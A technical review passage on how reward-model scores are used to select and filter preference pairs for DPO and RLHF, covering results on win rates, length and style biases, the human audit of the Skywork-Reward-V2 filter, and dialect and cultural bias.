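Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gives the widest reward gap and works well with five responses per prompt. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that it becomes less effective with many more. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, was 45.2% with five responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

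They then picked responses by where their rewards fell in each prompt's reward distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Seven positions gave 21 kinds of pair, and they trained four models on each kind. The table shows a follow-up with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 responses per prompt. Before training, this model's win rate was 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
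|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Using a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean beat using the lowest-scoring one by 7 to 11 points. Xiao and colleagues call this position critical, but when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, a rejected response at the mean did almost as well. The results are better evidence for avoiding the very worst response than for any exact position. Their practical recipe also supports this reading, because it uses the lowest-scoring of five random responses as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, and the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With that recipe, performance generally rose as the pool for the chosen response grew from five to 200.

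Training loss fell furthest on pairs made from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, and Xiao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. They support this interpretation with a calculation that puts the gap between the reward model's scores into the DPO loss. The DPO loss depends on the implicit margin rather than the reward model's gap, so the loss curves are stronger evidence than the calculation.

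*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how adding candidates widens the gap between the best and worst responses but leaves middling ones out of the comparisons. With five candidates, a response of median quality has a 12.5% chance of being the best or the worst. With 20, the chance is about 1 in 260,000, so the model learns almost nothing directly about how ordinary responses compare. The analysis assumes that the scores rank the responses correctly, which a real reward model's scores don't always do.

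### Dropping responses with unreliable rewards

Policy filtration selects responses during reinforcement learning, where there are no preference pairs. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's scores for computer programs with the programs' test results. High and low scores predicted correctness reliably, but middle scores didn't. Some of that difference is due to chance, because an average pass rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 0% or 100%.

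The method generates several responses to each prompt and trains mainly on the best and worst. One version pairs the best response with the worst, and another pairs the best with a random one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, several responses, no filter | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
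| Best response only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Best and random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best and worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

The second row is the fair baseline because it uses the same number of generated responses. With the best-and-random filter, the model solved four or five more problems than this baseline on each of HumanEval and LeetCode, which have about 160 problems each. The researchers reported each method's best result from five epochs. Training on the best responses alone did worse than using no filter, apparently because reinforcement learning needs bad examples too.

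Zhang and colleagues choose between filters by R², the share of the variation in true scores that the rewards explain. R² was 0.89 without a filter and 0.95 for the best and worst responses alone. But keeping only the extremes makes the true scores vary more, which raises R² even if the rewards are no more accurate. On school mathematics, the filter raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2% with a learned reward model, and from 82.1% to 83.8% with a reward that simply checked the final answer. Removing unreliable rewards can't explain the second gain when the answer check is correct. The baseline in this test was PPO with one response per prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra responses.

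The study directly measures reward exploitation. On HumanEval, the filtered policy earned about the same reward as the unfiltered policy with several responses, but it solved more problems. The code tests don't depend on the reward model, so the extra correct programs are a real improvement.

### Longer responses and other exploited biases

As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a bias in the reward model affects both which pairs are chosen for these datasets and how they are labeled, and there are no human labels to check it against. The reward model may, for example, favor long answers.

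*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) measured length bias in preference pairs labelled by the policy's own implicit rewards. The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length penalty, they were on average 21 characters shorter. Without a correction, another round of training on the policy's new responses would reinforce the preference for length.

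It is harder to tell whether the trained policies above became wordier, because the main results for RSO, RS-DPO and filtered DPO give win rates but no response lengths. DPO also lengthens responses without a reward model, so a study would have to show growth beyond that to attribute it to selection. For DPO without such selection, *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that average length rose from 59 to 68, from 203 to 248 and from 100 to 164 on three datasets, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found significant growth on two datasets of human feedback.

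Developers do filter pairs by length. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing the best and worst of four responses, as scored by the open model gpt-oss-120b, and excluding pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This removes the largest length differences but would still allow the chosen response to be 40% longer in every pair.

Correcting for length may also push the policy towards another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty. Responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of these side effects appeared without the penalty. They didn't test pairs selected by a reward model, but a similar shift could occur there.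 They also prove that scores on a fixed dataset can be identical whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another, so a developer has to check the trained policy's own responses for other biases as well as length.

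## Human checks of what filters keep and whose preferences they remove

Developers can test a filter directly by showing people samples of the labels it kept and the labels it rejected. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report such a test in *Skywork-Reward-V2* for 40 million public preference pairs that Skywork AI cleaned to train a series of reward models.

### How Skywork combined people and models

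Liu and colleagues gathered the pairs from more than 40 sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. They cleaned the pairs in two stages, and people took part only in the first, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, verified labels by hand. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. The paper puts the number of verified pairs at under 500,000, but its stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months would give roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Language models labelled the other pairs in this stage, given up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as context.

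A small-loss filter discards the pairs that its model gets wrong. Liu and colleagues instead used a reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to label next. In each round, they trained the model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. If the model gave a verified label a probability p of 0.5 or less, they fetched eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. Otherwise they fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. Language models then labelled the new pairs.

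The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. Liu and colleagues call the second model the gold reward model, though unlike the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment, it doesn't define which labels are correct. A pair stayed in the dataset if the gold model agreed with its label and either the best model or a group of language-model judges did too. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million, though they also tried reusing the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

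### What people thought of the filter's decisions

For the audit, Liu and colleagues drew random samples of kept and reversed labels and asked people whether they agreed with the labels. They repeated the audit with two of Skywork's older reward models as the filter.

| Filtering model | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
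| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

With the smaller, older model, 43% of the reversals overturned a label that people supported. Combining it with the larger model gave results between those of the two models alone. We would expect this if the models share most of their mistakes, as in the earlier shared-error calculation.

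These rates don't show how many good labels each filter loses, because that also depends on how many pairs it rejects. For a rough estimate, suppose the best and gold models together reject 35% of pairs, the share discarded from the dataset as a whole. People would then agree with about 59% of the original labels, and the smaller older model would have to reject about 40% of the same pairs to produce its audit results. For every 1,000 pairs, that gives:

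| | Smaller older model | Best and gold models |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, people agree with the label | 417 | 559 |
| Kept, people disagree | 187 | 91 |
| Rejected, people disagree with the original label | 226 | 322 |
| Rejected, people agree with it | 170 | 28 |

On this estimate, the filter with human-verified training data loses about a sixth as many good labels and keeps half as many bad ones.

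Liu and colleagues don't report how many pairs people judged, so the percentages have no margins of error. They also don't report who the judges were, whether the judges knew what the filter had decided, or what the results were by topic, language or type of bias. If the same small team judged the pairs and verified the gold model's training data, some of the agreement shows only that the model learned that team's standards.

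The 92% figure is also surprisingly high. When people relabelled the verified pairs without help from language models, they chose the verified label for 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Either the judges in the audit had the same tools as the annotators, or the sampled pairs were easier than average.

### Filtering without human guidance

Liu and colleagues also repeated the first stage without human labels. They kept the pairs whose labels matched the best reward model's preferences and had language models judge the rest without human examples. The table shows average scores on public tests of reward models.

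| Training data | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models only | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models only, plus reversed pairs | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, filtering by models alone scored 2 points above unfiltered data, and filtering with human guidance scored 6.8 points above it. The human-guided filter had almost reached the model-only filter's final score after one round. Reversing the rejected labels added 2 to 5 points at every checkpoint with human guidance, but lowered the score at seven of nine checkpoints (counting the one before the first round) without it. This fits the audit, since reversal can only help when most of the rejected labels are wrong.

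The human-guided data contain new human labels as well as filtered old ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o's labels similarly showed little gain until people supplied new information. The test without human guidance also stopped after the first stage because of cost, so it gives no direct evidence about the automatic filter that processed most of the data.

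Human attention alone helped only a little. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes from language models on what a good answer to each prompt required, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well.

### Accuracy and bias are different questions

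The audit supports the claim that people agree with this filter more often than with the older models, but that doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the filter reduces systematic biases. People disagreed with 14% of the labels the human-guided filter kept. If those labels mostly favoured long answers over better short ones, a policy would still learn to write long answers, and the overall disagreement rate would be the same 14%.

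RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses, provides better evidence. In its hard cases, the wrong response has the more appealing style. The older 27-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 42.1% of these cases, while a new 8-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data did so in 86.5%. The whole process therefore probably weakened the preference for style over substance. But the smallest new model, trained on the same data, scored only 54.8%, so cleaner data doesn't remove the bias from every model. The test also measures only the finished reward models, so its results don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the new labels.

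The annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better. The gold model therefore learned least from people about the cases where they disagree, and the audit doesn't show how it treats those cases. The dataset is also more than 95% English.

### A correct label for a short, plain answer

Several of the habits that a filtering model might pass on have been measured in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025).

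The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to reverse the change, so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models in the study were trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, which Liu and colleagues re-verified as their starting point.

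The reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60.1% of cases and the version with lists higher in 89.5%. Across all five features, their rankings contradicted the majority of the human judges 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness the rate was more than half, so a filter based on these models would do worse than chance on such pairs. For lists it was only about 15%, because people liked lists too, so a strong preference for a feature is not an error in itself.

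Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time, and a reward model can turn a slight tendency like this into a strong one. Across the five features, the average correlation between having a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

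An invented example shows how such a bias affects a filter. A user asks when a bridge opened. One response gives the year in a sentence, and the other gives it at the end of a bulleted history of the bridge. The short answer is better by 1 point on the filtering model's scale, but the model adds 1.5 points to the long one for its length and formatting. A signed filter at zero therefore removes the pair if the annotator correctly chose the short answer, because the reward margin is −0.5, and keeps it if the annotator wrongly chose the long one, because the margin is +0.5.

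With the same 1.5-point bonus, the threshold determines how unequal the treatment is:

| Margin threshold | A label for the short answer survives if that answer is | A label for the long answer survives if that answer is |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | better by more than 0.5 | worse by less than 2.5 |
| 0 | better by more than 1.5 | worse by less than 1.5 |
| 1.39 | better by more than 2.89 | worse by less than 0.11 |

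A high threshold, often a way to get cleaner labels, leaves only the short answers that are far better than their rivals.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs in which the worse response was rewritten to show one of the features. The rate at which the models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery. The models' average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer choosing a filtering model by that benchmark would not have noticed the biases or the improvement. All the prompts were single questions in English, and the rewritten responses may exaggerate features that are subtler in real data.

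### Biases that several reward models share

Combining reward models doesn't remove the biases they share. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) looked for such biases in seven public reward models. Each model scored the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, and Elle compared the resulting distributions with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Part of the similarity may come from the method, since a model whose scores are nearly equal will match any group whose answers are evenly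 spread. Elle also didn't filter any preference pairs, so the study gives a reason to expect committees to favour some groups' labels but doesn't measure whether they do.

Research on dialect comes closer to testing filtering. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rules to translate the prompts and both responses of 1,843 RewardBench pairs into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. Agreement with the labels fell for all 17 reward models, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Average agreement fell from about 78% to 74%. A filter that removes pairs with a negative reward margin would therefore remove about 26 of every 100 translated pairs instead of 22, although translation leaves the labels unchanged and should preserve the meaning.

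A general penalty for the dialect can't explain this, because it would leave the margin unchanged. The models seem to judge translated responses less reliably. Some of the effect may come from the translation, since speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of such text at only about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues had the models score matched texts written by people, 11 of the 17 gave the African American Language version the higher average score, though two of those differences were not significant.

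In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten newer reward models on reasoning problems written in standard English and African American English, pairing both versions of each problem with the same answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. A filter compares two responses to the same prompt, so a difference that depends only on the prompt's dialect wouldn't affect its decisions.

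### Training on the labels a general model contradicts

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual filter. They want reward models that reflect a particular country's preferences, so they keep the pairs whose labels a general reward model contradicts and discard those it agrees with. Their data come from PRISM, in which people from many countries scored language models' responses in conversations, often about controversial subjects.

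Their results also show how many labels an ordinary filter would remove in each country. The table gives the share of test pairs that each of two general reward models ranks opposite to the label, calculated from the models' published accuracy.

| Country | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 48% | 48% |
| Chile | 45% | 36% |
| New Zealand | 43% | 38% |
| Australia | 40% | 34% |
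| Canada | 40% | 31% |
| Israel | 37% | 37% |
| South Africa | 36% | 37% |

A signed filter at zero would remove almost half of the Mexican pairs under either model. But Oh and colleagues left out the United States and Britain, which they count as the majority, so there is no baseline for judging whether other countries lose more. Countries needed just over 20 participants to be included, and 15% of participants went into the test set, so some of these figures may reflect the tastes of only a few people.

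Keeping only the contradicted pairs left about half of the training data with the OpenAssistant model and a third with Tülu 3. Oh and colleagues also gave each pair a weight of e^(m/β), capped at 1, where m is the general model's reward margin. With β = 1, a margin of −0.5 gives a weight of 0.61, and a margin of −2 gives 0.14. The method therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements. The next table shows average accuracy over the seven countries, first on all test pairs and then on only those that the general model contradicts.

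| Training data | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, contradicted pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from the country | 58.6% | – | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Contradicted pairs, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Contradicted pairs, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Same method, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

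Training on contradicted pairs alone failed on the full test set. With weighting, the OpenAssistant version beat training on all the data by 0.6 points overall and by 13 points on the contradicted pairs, so it captured more of what was distinctive about each country. But the overall gain came entirely from Mexico, where accuracy rose by 6.7 points, and four of the other six countries did worse. With Tülu 3, filtering didn't beat ordinary training.

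The tuned version had the best overall score with OpenAssistant, but on the contradicted pairs it was hardly better than ordinary training. Its looser cutoff also includes pairs whose labels the general model assigns a probability of up to 70%, so its success is weaker evidence about contradicted labels.

Oh and colleagues compared selection by the general model with random selection, a control that many filtering studies lack. With the same weights and the same number of pairs, 58% of the total, accuracy was 63.7% with the general model's selection and 60.3% with random selection. The general model's scores helped identify useful pairs, including pairs that an ordinary filter would have thrown away.

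Both approaches treat the most strongly contradicted labels as unreliable. An ordinary filter with a threshold of zero also discards mildly contradicted labels, while this method gives them the most influence on training. A developer who wants to keep such preferences could set the filter's threshold well below zero.

### Topics that disappear

Filters can also change what a dataset is about. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined five public preference datasets into a new mixture. They kept a pair if a reward model agreed with its label, a language model rated the prompt as good or excellent, and the chosen response scored above a cutoff. They then compared the mixture with TuluDPO, its largest source.

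| Category | TuluDPO | First mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 48.6% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Reasoning | 19.0% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Coding | 12.7% | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Mathematics | 5.3% | 24.8% | 19.6% |

The share of reasoning prompts fell by more than two thirds in the first mixture. A Llama model trained on this mixture scored slightly higher on average than one trained on TuluDPO but did worse at following precise instructions (79.4% against 80.4%). Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts. The score for following instructions rose to 81.1%.

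The percentages are hard to interpret because the shares of mathematics and coding fell after the researchers added pairs in both categories, which couldn't happen if the figures described the whole dataset. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. It is also unclear which rule removed the missing topics. The cutoff on the chosen response's score probably contributed, because reward scores aren't comparable between prompts, so a single cutoff can remove much of a topic whose responses score low.

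None of these studies counts how many pairs a filter removes in each language or compares removal rates across annotator groups within one dataset.

### Contradicted labels that are mistakes

Some of the labels that filters remove are wrong, so keeping every unusual label would keep those errors too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates real differences of opinion from errors caused by carelessness, misunderstood instructions or technical faults. It attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure error. But a label that conflicts with a pattern learned from many other labels is more likely to be an error than a typical disagreement is.

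PRISM, the source of the country preferences above, contains inconsistent scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that when the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of 44 such inconsistencies between identical exchanges involved content that gave no basis for a preference. Pairs built from such scores can contradict a general reward model without reflecting anything about the person's country. Oh and colleagues give strongly contradicted labels less weight, partly because some may be annotator errors.

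Inconsistent answers to repeated questions can also help find bad labels without a reward model. In the other dataset the researchers examined, PluriHarms, annotators' demographic traits and political views explained little or none of the variation in how consistent they were. Removing inconsistent annotators should therefore be less likely to exclude a particular group than removing labels that conflict with a reward model's scores. It still isn't neutral, because the more consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Repeated questions also can't show that two people understand "helpful" differently, since each may apply their own meaning consistently. But repeating even a small set of pairs would help distinguish an annotator with an unusual, stable preference from one who is guessing, which a reward margin can't do.
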